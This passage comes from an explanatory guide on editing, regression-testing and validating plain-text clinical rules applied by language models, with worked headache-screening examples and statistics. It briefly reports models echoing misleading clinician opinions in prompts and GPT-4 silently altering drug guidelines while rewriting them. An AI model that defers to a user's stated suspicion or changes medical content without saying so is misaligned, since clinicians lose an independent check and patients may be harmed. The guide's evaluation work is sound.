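The middle column appears to count a step if the model repeated it in any of the 20 runs, so a single run would look better. It also includes steps that a model would have proposed without seeing the clinician's list. Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, but seeing the list raised its overlap with them by at most about half a percentage point. For GPT-4o, the increase was 34 points. The filter needs 20 runs per patient and could discard good advice that a model gives in fewer than half of them. A remedy that needs less computation was to state in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models, and it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of expert input.

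A plain-text rule reduces the influence of a clinician's opinion on the result, because the model has to judge stated criteria instead of proposing a diagnosis. But the records contain many other doctors' opinions, and the person running the rule may add another. If a doctor writes "I think this is migraine, please check" and the model agrees, its agreement is worth little as a second opinion. The doctor should leave the suspicion out of the prompt and compare it with the verdicts afterwards. Removing earlier diagnoses from the record is harder, since some criteria depend on them. The migraine rule's line against inferring a symptom from a diagnosis is meant to limit their influence, and adding "Referred with suspected migraine" to a few test notes will show whether the model follows it.

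## Editing the rules and keeping them current

Maintaining plain-text rules takes more than the ability to write, although supporters sometimes claim otherwise. A headache specialist can add a sentence to the migraine rule in a minute, without a programmer, but finding out how it affects the system's decisions takes much longer. Liu and colleagues warn in their tutorial for clinicians that minor changes in a prompt's wording, structure or tone can markedly affect the accuracy of the output. The cancer teams that Sivaraman and colleagues followed also had trouble with most of their tasks.

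### One guideline change from start to finish

Suppose a hospital updates its headache guideline to recommend an urgent review for patients aged 50 or over with a new headache. Such a headache can be the first sign of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The hospital uses the repaired migraine rule, which doesn't mention age.

The editor first has to find every rule that the recommendation affects. A search for "urgent review" would find the migraine rule, but a search for the guideline's name would miss it, because the rule's source line cites only ID Migraine. This is a good reason to give a source for each line of a rule as well as for the whole rule.

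The editor then adds a sentence after the one about sudden severe headaches:

> If the patient is 50 or older and the headaches are new, answer "urgent review", whatever the result below. (Source: hospital headache guideline, December 2026. Reason: possible giant cell arteritis.)

If a rule executor makes the final decision, its code needs a matching line.

Programmers track changes to code with version-control software, which works just as well for plain text. It stores every version and shows who changed which words. The entry for this edit would list the author, date, reason and source. The test results and the name of the person who approved the edit would be added later.

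The team then runs a *regression test*, rerunning a fixed set of cases to see which decisions have changed. Reviewers have to update the reference answers first, because the new recommendation changes the right answer for some patients. They also need to check that the set includes enough patients over 50 with new headaches, since a random sample of records may contain very few.

Someone then reads every changed decision, and a second clinician approves the edit or sends it back. Some edits also need regulatory review. The hospital releases a *locked version*, a fixed combination of rules, model version, settings and record-retrieval method that it has tested as one unit. It keeps the previous version so it can revert. Storing the version number with each decision lets staff find the patients assessed with a faulty version.

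### Reading the changed decisions

Suppose the new version is run on 500 cases, and 14 decisions change from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. The net gain is 8 cases, or 1.6 percentage points.

An exact McNemar test estimates how easily chance could produce such a split. It ignores the cases that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate overall, each of the other 20 cases would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 is:

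p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2^20 = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. A split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in eight even if the edit made no overall difference, so the net gain may be chance. The same proportions in a test of 1,000 cases (28 against 12) would give a p of about 0.02.

The hospital can't simply keep the old version, which no longer follows the guideline. So the useful question is what went wrong in the six new errors, and only reading them will answer it. They might turn out like this:

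| New errors | What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Patients over 50 who have had headaches for decades, now marked "urgent review" | Repair the new sentence |
| 1 | A 34-year-old whose light criterion moved from "not met" to "not documented" | Rerun both versions several times |
| 1 | The new decision is right and the reference answer is wrong | Correct the reference answer |

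The four patients expose a conflict within the rule. Its opening paragraph tells the model to count only events from the past three months. A model that follows this instruction will ignore a 2019 note about headaches and treat the current ones as new. The editor wrote a sensible sentence, but it clashed with another one several lines above. A repaired version might read:

> If the patient is 50 or older and the headaches are new, answer "urgent review", whatever the result below. To decide whether they are new, use the whole record, not only the past three months.

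Reference answers are wrong often enough to be worth checking. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, reviewed 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had reported and the human reference labels had not, and judged 45 of them probably valid. In the headache test, correcting the one wrong answer changes the split to 15 against 5 and p to 0.04. That crosses the usual 0.05 threshold, but a result that depends on one label is weak evidence. The reviewers should also recheck the 14 improvements as carefully, because rechecking only the apparent errors would favour the new version.

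After the repair, the team has to rerun all 500 cases, because the repair is itself an edit. Each round also fits the wording more closely to those cases, so the team needs a separate set for a final check. For example, in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) fixed the lists of records in advance, gave each list a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration, locked the prompts, and used the final set once.

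### Why a small edit can have distant effects

Changing any word in a prompt's rules can affect how the model applies the other rules, because it processes them all together. A new sentence about age may change the model's answer about nausea, even though the two have no logical connection. In ordinary code, a programmer can trace which later steps use a value and often show that a change can't affect anything else, but a prompt offers no such guarantee.

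One way to limit this is to judge each criterion in a separate call. If the editor changes the urgent-review criterion, the nausea prompt stays the same, and its verdict can change only through run-to-run variation. Definitions also work better this way, as Wu and colleagues found for headache danger signs. Separate calls cost more, and an edit to any instructions they share, such as the three-month limit, still affects all of them.

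### How much wording matters

Murin's study gives the most detailed medical measurements. It used three prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries: one in continuous prose, one that told the model to quote evidence before answering, and one written as a questionnaire. Switching between prompts changed GPT-5.4's choice of the main reason for admission, from 47 categories, in about one summary in eight. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano changed its choice in 26% to 32% of summaries.

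The prompts also covered 17 facts, such as whether the patient had kidney injury, each recorded as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Only 2% of the disagreements between two prompts were between "yes" and "no", and more than two-thirds were between "no" and "not documented". For some rules this is harmless, because both answers mean that the criterion has not been met. However, the migraine rule returns a negative screen only if at least two features are "not met", so a change from "no" to "not documented" can turn a negative result into an undetermined one.

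These three prompts differ far more than two versions of a rule normally would, and many of the 47 categories overlap, so one in eight is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary edit. Murin also had no human labels, so the study measured how consistent the answers were, not how accurate.

Other medical studies suggest that rewording affects strong models less than weak ones. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that read medical images and found that frontier models gave stable answers across four equivalent wordings, while weaker open models often changed theirs. Hier and colleagues varied the length of their rules and definitions and found only modest differences in GPT-5.2's performance, but they used only 10 notes with 17 features each. A wording that altered one judgment in a hundred would have changed only one or two of those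 170 judgments.

An edit can also leave the diagnosis unchanged but break something else. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model that still chose the correct diagnosis, a chronic lung disease, after the prompt's vocabulary changed, but no longer followed an accompanying instruction. A regression test that compared only diagnoses would have missed this. In a rule-based system, the model could stop following an instruction to quote a supporting passage.

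Changes meant to improve a prompt can also make a model perform worse. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025), two prompting strategies both made Llama 3.3 70B worse at recommending treatment and Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at listing possible diagnoses. The study suggests that longer prompts may have distracted the models from the relevant facts, but its design could not confirm this.

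Anyone who tests rewordings has to check that they mean the same thing. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that common similarity scores can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. They generated 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical exam questions and kept 1,761 after checks by software, two language models and a clinician. Across 16 small models, extra medical training did not reliably make answers more stable, and the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers would change. A model's high confidence or medical branding is therefore not a good reason for an editor to skip testing.

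### How many rules a model can follow

Rule sets tend to grow, because every incident and guideline update adds a sentence and people rarely delete one. The best measurements of the effect come from outside medicine. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules about a piece of writing, such as which words to include and how many paragraphs to write. By 80 rules, the share of answers that followed every rule had fallen to zero for all five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

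This sounds worse than it is, because small error rates add up, as they do when a trial requires ten criteria. A model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of them in fewer than half of its answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) similarly found that models followed individual instructions fairly well but became less likely to follow all of them as the number rose. Eliav's rules all constrained the same short text, so clinical criteria may be easier to follow. A model can judge nausea without also having to satisfy the light criterion.

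In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many rules a single model could follow, using the simplest rules possible. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these numbers don't transfer to current models, but the finding that the limit depended on how often the rules applied is still useful.

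Kutomanov also reviews earlier work on the order of instructions. In a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best model included 68% of them when given all 500. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones. An older study found that some models favoured the start of a list and others the end. Eliav likewise found that moving the rules from the system prompt (the standing instructions) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one. An order that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for its replacement.

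Conflict between instructions is another reason long lists fail. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions at once and found that growing conflict between them was an important cause of the decline. They also built a tool that scores how much a set of instructions conflicts. In the headache example, a time limit conflicted with a question about the past, although each sentence was reasonable by itself. An editor should therefore read the whole rule after each change and delete lines that no longer serve a purpose.

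### When the model changes and the rules do not

A rule's text leaves many small decisions to the model, such as how sick a patient must feel to count as nauseated, and a new model may make them differently. If the hospital uses a general model name such as "latest", the provider may replace the model behind it, and decisions can then change even though nobody has edited a rule.

In Murin's results, switching from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 with the same prompt changed the main reason for admission in 46% to 48% of summaries. Moving from a small model to a large one is probably a bigger change than most updates, so this doesn't predict the effect of a typical update. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the larger model put 26% of its labels in catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 44% for the smaller one. But a hospital that tracked admissions by category would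 still see large shifts in its figures with no change in its patients.

Outputs differed most between prompts for common catch-all categories and least for rare conditions with clear diagnostic signs. This suggests that precise criteria also help keep outputs consistent when the model changes, though Murin did not test that directly.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by requesting a dated model version, as Murin and Hier and colleagues did, and by treating a new version as a rule edit that needs a full regression test. Providers eventually withdraw old versions. A hospital then can't return to its old system even if it restores the old rules, so it needs to test the replacement while the old model is still running. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep it for as long as it likes. Hier and colleagues found one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, useful but less accurate than GPT-5.2.

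Even with the rules and model fixed, identical inputs can give different outputs. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a score for each possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a token that doesn't have the highest score. At zero, it should always pick the highest, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers handle many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many arrive at once. The differences in scores are normally too small to affect the output. But if "not met" and "not documented" have almost equal scores, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and the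 model then writes the rest of its answer to fit that choice.

In *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured repeatability by asking two models to classify 385 recommendations about drugs and genes, 20 times each. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer 97.8% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98.9% of the time. The models chose from a short list of actions, such as changing the dose, which probably made their answers more repeatable. Their most frequent answers matched the experts' in about 93% of cases, so the models made some errors repeatedly.

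Epstein's two runs at the lowest randomness setting differed on 2.8% of answers. At that rate, about 14 of the 500 headache cases would change without any edit, so much of the 14-to-6 split could be run-to-run variation. Before testing an edit, the team should run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary. It should then run each changed case several times under both versions. If the 34-year-old's verdict alternates under both, the edit did not cause the change, but the criterion about light may need clearer wording.

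### Edits drafted by a model

A language model can also edit the rules, but it writes fluently enough that mistakes are easy to miss. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4 rewrite 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines to make them clearer without changing their content. Readability improved only slightly. Three intensive care pharmacists compared the rewrites with the originals across 153 subsections. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 20% of the subsections, an addition in 5% and a change of meaning in 12%. GPT-4 had changed "hypotension" to "hypertension" in one place and "mg/mL" to "mg" in another.

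Several safeguards failed. The prompt required GPT-4 to keep the similarity between old and new text above 0.9, but the model had no way to calculate this, and three guidelines fell below that level. A high score also didn't ensure few problems, since the amiodarone guideline scored 0.95 but was among the four with the most problems. Human review was also less reliable than it might seem. Of the 55 problems, 36 were each noticed by only one of the three pharmacists. Some of these may have been false alarms, but a single reviewer would probably have missed many real problems.

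Some of the omissions resulted from a human mistake. Jones and colleagues had misread an earlier recommendation and told GPT-4 to remove infusion bag sizes, which nurses need to know. GPT-4 did so in multiple guidelines, and 6 of the 12 comments about omissions in the dilution section were about this.

Jones and colleagues recommend that software check for essential content, for example that every medicine is still present and in the right order. For a plain-text rule, a program could list every number, unit, drug name and negation that differs between the two versions. Asking the model for a single changed sentence is also safer than asking for a new version of the whole rule, because there is less to compare. Models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer such mistakes, but rarer mistakes are harder for a tired reviewer to find.

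A November 2026 news report, *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026), is more encouraging. It describes an evaluation in which AI updated decision pathways for cancer pain, fatigue and depression and matched expert recommendations. The errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice, but an omission can make a pathway unsafe. For example, a patient could come to harm if a depression pathway leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, even though every remaining sentence may be correct. The report is weaker evidence than the pharmacists' detailed comparison because it is a news summary.

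Models are easier to supervise when they do a narrower job. Hsu and colleagues used two models to sort recommendations for a hospital's decision support system, and sent every disagreement to a pharmacist. The models agreed on 341 of the 385 recommendations, which left 44 to review. Only one of the agreed answers was wrong. It concerned an antidepressant for which the guideline advised different actions for different genetic types. Both models chose a dose change, while the experts chose a different drug. Running both models 20 times on the full set cost 76 cents.

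### Automatic prompt optimisation

A program can also edit the rules without an expert. In *automatic prompt optimisation*, the program generates new versions of a prompt, scores them on a set of cases, keeps the best and repeats. The method is attractive because people struggle to predict which wording will work.

Murin used a procedure of this kind on the questionnaire prompt, whose outputs often differed from those of the other two. For example, it tended to produce "no" for cognitive impairment where they produced "not documented". GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompt using a sample of the disagreements. Software then checked that the new version produced the right number of fields, used only permitted values, and did not rename or remove any fields. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75.

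The fall shows that the method can change a model's behaviour efficiently, but not that the answers became more accurate, because the target was agreement with the other two prompts. The count also came from the same 150 notes that guided the rewriting. On 150 new notes, overall agreement between the prompts was about the same as on the original ones, which is reassuring. But the four software checks test only the form of the output, so a rewrite that changed the medical meaning of a field could pass them all.

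Optimising the rules against human labels could improve accuracy, but it could also introduce shortcuts. Suppose most patients with a positive migraine screen in the test set take triptans, a class of migraine drugs. An optimiser might add the line "If the patient takes a triptan, treat light sensitivity as met." The score would rise, and the line would look like one a clinician might write. Yet it contradicts the rule's ban on inferring symptoms from prescriptions, and it would fail for patients who have never received treatment. No guideline supports the line and no expert chose it. Instructions produced this way are readable, but they are close to a trained classifier because their only justification is that they fitted the test cases.

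The method doesn't always work either. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original and improved versions of two guidelines and asked it to write prompts that would turn one into the other. The prompts were so ineffective that the researchers left them out of the final experiments. An optimiser is probably best used to suggest changes. A clinician can then consider each change separately and accept it only if there is a medical reason and a source that would justify the line even without the higher score.

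### Compared with recoding or retraining

Hospitals can also maintain a system by changing hand-written code or retraining a classifier. The work differs as follows:

| | Plain-text rule | Hand-coded rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the change | A clinician edits a sentence | A programmer changes the code with a clinician's help | Developers relabel cases and fit the model again |
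| Decisions the change can affect | Any that use the same prompt | Those that depend on the changed code | Any |
| Changes for the same input without an edit | Possible after a model update, and sometimes between runs | None | Normally none |

For the headache guideline, a programmer could add the age condition in minutes if the record stored when the headaches began. It usually doesn't, so someone would have to find the date in the notes. The developers of a classifier would need examples of older patients with new headaches, which could take months to collect.

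A classifier may need more than 80 labelled notes to work well. When Hier and colleagues fitted one to 80 notes at a time, it performed poorly on 17 features of multiple sclerosis, while GPT-5.2 needed only the written definitions. They caution that 80 notes are too few for a fair test of classifiers in general. Once fitted, a classifier is more consistent than a language model. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, conventional classifiers gave the same predictions every time, while the language models' answers varied with the format of the prompt.

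Plain-text rules are clearly faster to change. Their advantage is smaller once testing is included, because a regression test also needs several hundred cases with reliable answers, and clinicians have to review those answers whenever the guideline changes. A hospital that skips this work can still edit its rules in a minute, but it will find errors such as the four wrongly flagged patients only when the clinic receiving them reports the problem.

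## Designing a validation study

A regression test compares two versions of a rule on cases the team already knows. A validation study estimates how often a locked version will be right about new patients, so it needs patients whose cases weren't used to write the rule. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy, has reviewers define the ideal trial before they assess any real one. A hospital planning its own study can start the same way and then decide which departures from the ideal it can accept.

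Suppose the hospital wants to run its headache rule on the record of every patient who mentions a headache at its general clinics, and to call in those marked "urgent review". Suppose also that 2% of all patients who mention a headache need an urgent review. All figures for this hospital are invented.

### The decision and the harm of each error

The team first writes down what happens after each answer. With a rule for giant cell arteritis, for example, a flagged patient sees a specialist within days, and nobody contacts the rest. A missed patient could go blind, while a wrongly flagged one loses a morning and worries for a few days. The team can't tell whether a sensitivity of 95% is good enough until it decides roughly how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

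*Net benefit* is a measure that uses such a rate. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging studies of prediction models, list it among the appropriate measures of performance. It counts the patients correctly flagged and subtracts those wrongly flagged, after scaling them down to reflect the smaller harm. Suppose the specialists would accept 20 unnecessary reviews to catch one patient who needs one. Among 10,000 patients, a rule with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 190 of the 200 who need a review, and 490 others:

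190 − 490/20 = 165.5

Calling in everybody would score 200 − 9,800/20 = −290, which is worse than calling in nobody (0). But if the specialists are so overstretched that they would accept only two unnecessary reviews per patient caught, the rule scores 190 − 490/2 = −55 with the same accuracy as before, and the hospital is better off without it.

### Sampling real patients

The study should take consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry conditions between two dates, because researchers who pick the records themselves tend to pick tidy ones, which are the easiest to judge. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to an older list after consultation with more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial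 Intelligence) checklist* requires studies to report whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and to list exclusions of data separately from exclusions of patients. Exclusions of data are especially important for a system that reads notes, because a team that drops records with missing or scanned notes removes the patients most likely to get a wrong answer.

When a condition is rare, researchers are tempted to *enrich* the test set with extra positive cases, often until they make up half of it. This inflates the positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence:

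PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 10,000 patients, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%.

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% |

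If a team measures a positive predictive value of 95% on a test set where half the patients need a review, the value will be much lower in a clinic where only 2% do. At that prevalence, specificity would have to reach about 98% for even half of the flagged patients to need a review.

Enrichment can also distort sensitivity and specificity. If the positive cases come from a specialist ward and the negative ones are healthy volunteers, both groups are easier to classify than the patients in a general clinic. The STARD-AI checklist therefore requires authors to describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other diagnoses the rest had. An enriched set is still useful for finding why a rule misses patients. But if researchers changed the balance of cases during development, Moons and colleagues want the evaluation to use data with the natural balance.

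### How many patients the study needs

What a study can establish about sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the condition, however many others take part. Suppose the rule detects 57 of 60 such patients, or 95%. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 60 and z = 1.96, this is 0.923 ± 0.060, or about 86% to 98%. The study can't rule out that the rule misses one patient in seven. (The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit of 100.5%, so it is a poor choice for results near 100%.)

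At 2% prevalence, the team needs about 3,000 consecutive patients to find 60 cases. Narrowing the interval to about 91–97% takes 200 cases, which requires 10,000 patients.

A rule that misses none of 300 cases could still be missing one case in 100 overall. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases is (1 − m)^300, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. When a study finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Finding 300 cases at 2% prevalence would take about 15,000 patients.

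Specialists can't examine 10,000 people, so the team might have them assess all the flagged patients and a random sample of the others. Without that sample, the team couldn't estimate sensitivity. Even with it, the estimate of sensitivity is much less precise than the estimate of PPV. In the example, the rule flags 680 patients and leaves 9,320 unflagged, of whom 10 need a review. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged patients will contain about one of those 10. If the specialists find exactly one, the 95% interval for the total number missed runs from less than 1 to about 52, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to almost 100%. The team can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily from unflagged patients at higher risk, such as those over 50 with a raised inflammation marker, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

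### Setting the reference standard

At least two experts should label each patient independently, without seeing the system's output, and a third can settle their disagreements. The study should report how often the first two agreed before that. Raw agreement looks high when a condition is uncommon, because the experts agree about all the obvious negatives. Suppose two specialists label 500 patients. Both mark 40 as positive and 430 as negative, and they split on 30, with each marking 15 of those positive. They agree on 94% of patients. But each marked 11% of patients positive, so they would have agreed on 0.11² + 0.89² = 80.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

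κ = (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.69

When one specialist marked a patient positive, the other agreed only 73% of the time (40 of 55). If specialists disagree this much about who needs an urgent review, the criterion probably needs rewriting before anyone tests a model on it.

For a rare condition, even a small error rate in the reference labels can make a good system look bad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients need a review, and the experts label all 200 correctly but also mislabel 1% of the rest (98 patients) as needing one. A system that made no errors would flag only 200 of the 298 patients labelled as needing a review, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%.

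The evidence the experts need depends on what the study is meant to measure. To judge whether the model read the notes correctly, they should read the same notes. To judge whether the patient has migraine or needs an urgent review, they need evidence from outside the notes, such as an interview, an examination or later test results. In Lipton and colleagues' study of ID Migraine, a headache expert evaluated the patients in person. A study that relies only on the notes can't support a claim about diagnosis, because both the model and the experts would miss any symptom that nobody recorded.

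Moons and colleagues ask whether the people who determined the outcome did so without using the data the model relied on. Many studies of note-reading systems would fail this test. They often use diagnosis codes as labels because these require no extra labelling, but hospital coders often assign the codes after reading the discharge summary. When a model reads the same summary and agrees with the code, the agreement may show only that the coder and the model relied on the same sentence. If the doctor who wrote that sentence was wrong, the model and the label are both wrong, but the model's answer is counted as correct.

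### Notes that give away the answer

A record may also state the diagnosis outright. If an eye clinic's letter mentions that the patient has been on treatment for giant cell arteritis since March, a model can answer correctly without applying the rule. The team can prevent some of this by cutting each record off when the rule would have run, which removes later letters and results. Moons and colleagues include a question on whether the information a model used would have been available when the model was intended to be used.

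The team should report results separately for patients whose notes already contain the diagnosis. Suppose 60 patients need a review, and 40 of them have the diagnosis in their notes. If the rule catches 39 of those 40 and 16 of the other 20, overall sensitivity is 92% (55 of 60). But sensitivity is 80% for patients without a recorded diagnosis, who are the ones the screen is mainly meant to find.

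### Revising labels after seeing the model's answers

Experts are sometimes wrong, as Hier and colleagues found, so it's natural to recheck their labels when a model disagrees. But if they recheck only the disagreements, the model's score can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a system disagrees with the experts on 40 of 500 patients, for an accuracy of 92%. The experts reread those 40 records with the system's quotations in front of them and change 20 labels to match the system's, which raises its accuracy to 96%. Nobody rechecks the other 460 patients, so any errors that the experts and the system share remain. The experts may also have changed some correct labels, since experiments have shown that doctors often give up a right answer when a model offers a wrong one.

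A fairer method is to give the disputed records to new experts, mixed with a random sample of undisputed ones, without revealing which label came from the system. The study should report scores against both the original and the revised labels. The STARD-AI checklist requires authors to state whether the assessors of the reference standard had access to the system's results, and this requirement also applies to a second round of labelling.

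### Tuning on one set and testing once on another

The team edits its rules on a *tuning set* and measures accuracy on a separate *test set*. Researchers new to language models sometimes skip the split because they haven't trained anything, but choosing a prompt by its score is a form of fitting. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 200 cases, and each prompt is really 90% accurate. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores would be about 94% by luck alone. (Scores on the same cases tend to rise and fall together, so the real inflation would be smaller.)

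The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* covers whether test data are independent of the data used for prompt engineering, and requires the data to be split by patient. Doctors copy paragraphs from one visit to the next, so splitting by note could put the same sentences in both sets. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as a single final evaluation on unseen data, whose results aren't used to revise the design.

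Before opening the test set, the team should lock the rule and write down a pass mark. It might require the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be above 90%. With 60 cases, the rule could then miss only one, because missing two would put the lower end at 89%. The team should work this out before the study. If the rule fails, the team can read the errors and repair it, but the repaired version must be tested on new patients because the old test set has become tuning data.

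Published cases carry a further risk because the model may have seen them in training. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises this problem for radiology, and Mese and colleagues recommend reporting when a dataset became public so that readers can compare that date with the model's training cutoff. Using a hospital's own recent records avoids most of this risk.

### Scoring criteria, decisions and repeated runs

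The team should score each criterion as well as the final decision, because two wrong verdicts can cancel out and leave the decision correct. Separate scores also show which line of the rule needs work. For each criterion, a three-by-three table should show how often each combination of expert and model verdicts ("met", "not met" or "not documented") occurred, because confusing "not met" with "not documented" has different consequences from confusing "met" with "not met".

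Undetermined results need a policy as well. Suppose that of 60 patients with migraine, the screen marks 45 positive, 5 negative and 10 undetermined.

| Treatment of undetermined results | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Counted as missed | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Counted as found, because staff phone the patient | 55 of 60 (92%) |

The right choice is the one that matches what the clinic will do. The third is justified only if staff will actually phone and the call will settle the matter. The STARD-AI checklist requires authors to explain how they handled such results.

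Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the team should run every test case several times and report how many patients got different decisions. Five runs on 60 patients produce 300 results, but the uncertainty is still close to that of 60 patients. If 285 results are correct, treating them as independent gives a confidence interval of 92% to 97%, which is too narrow. If the hospital will act on a single run, the main result should also come from a single run, because taking the majority of five answers tests a system that runs five times. Mese and colleagues recommend reporting the number of attempts and how the researchers chose among the outputs.

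### Other hospitals, other patients and live records

A rule isn't trained on a hospital's data as a classifier would be, but the people who wrote it learned from reading local notes, with local abbreviations and templates. Doctors at another hospital may write "HA x3/12" instead of "headaches for three months". *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) cautions against claiming universal validation from a single figure, because performance can shift between sites and over time at one site. Investigators should therefore test the locked version, unchanged, on consecutive patients at a second hospital. If that hospital has to edit the rule first, the edited rule is a new version and needs its own test patients.

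Small groups of patients are hard to assess. If only 6 of the 60 cases are patients who spoke through an interpreter, and the rule catches all 6, the interval for sensitivity still runs from 61% to 100%. The team can collect extra cases from groups where it has reason to expect problems, and report them separately so they don't distort the overall figures.

The next stage is *silent running*, in which the system processes live records but the treating doctors don't see its output. This exposes problems that a study of old records misses, such as notes that are unfinished when the rule runs, laboratory results that arrive an hour later, or retrieval software that fetches the wrong visit. It also shows the real prevalence, and so the number of flags per day. A clinic that sees 50 eligible patients each working day would need about 60 working days to reach 3,000 patients and 60 cases.

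Before the study starts, the team has to agree on what to do if the silent system flags a patient who seems to be in danger and whom no doctor has called in. A clinician who isn't setting the reference labels could check the urgent flags every day. This would make the study less silent, but leaving a possible bleed unread in a research database would be hard to justify.

### Testing whether the model follows the rule

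High accuracy doesn't prove that the model is applying the written rule. If the rule matches ordinary medical practice, a model that ignored it and relied on its training would give mostly the same answers. That model would give wrong answers once a hospital changed the rule to something unusual, and being able to make those edits is much of the reason for using plain text.

Three kinds of test can separate the two. Each is cheap enough to run on tuning cases before the main study. For the headache rule, they might look like this:

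| Test | Change | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | A patient with a new headache becomes 50 instead of 49 | "Urgent review" |
| Move a threshold | "50 or older" becomes "40 or older", for a patient of 44 with a new headache | "Urgent review" |
| Reverse a threshold | "50 or older" becomes "under 50", for a patient of 62 with a new headache | No "urgent review" on grounds of age |
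| Reword | "50 or older" becomes "at least 50 years of age" | None |

For all of these, the patients should have no other reason for an urgent review. An editor who changes a fact has to change it everywhere, including in the date of birth and any copied paragraphs, or the note will contradict itself.

The fairest way to score the first test is in pairs, giving credit only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always answers "urgent review" gets half of the notes right but none of the pairs. Pairs also need a lower pass mark, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get both members of a pair right only 81% of the time. Values just on either side of a limit are the most informative, because a model that handles ages 30 and 80 correctly may only be treating headaches in old people as more worrying, without applying the limit.

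The team can test whether the model follows a written rule that conflicts with its training by changing the rule's threshold. The headache rule, for example, requires urgent review for a sudden severe headache that peaked within one hour, whereas the usual medical definition of a thunderclap headache requires a peak within one minute. A patient whose headache peaked after 20 minutes meets only the hospital's criterion. The test needs cases like this, where the two definitions give different answers, because other cases are uninformative. The team should run these cases under the usual threshold first. If the model gets 96 of 100 right in that run, then follows an altered threshold in 70 and gives the old answer in 27, it is probably reverting to its training in about a quarter of cases. Without the first run, the team could not estimate how many of those 27 were ordinary reading errors.

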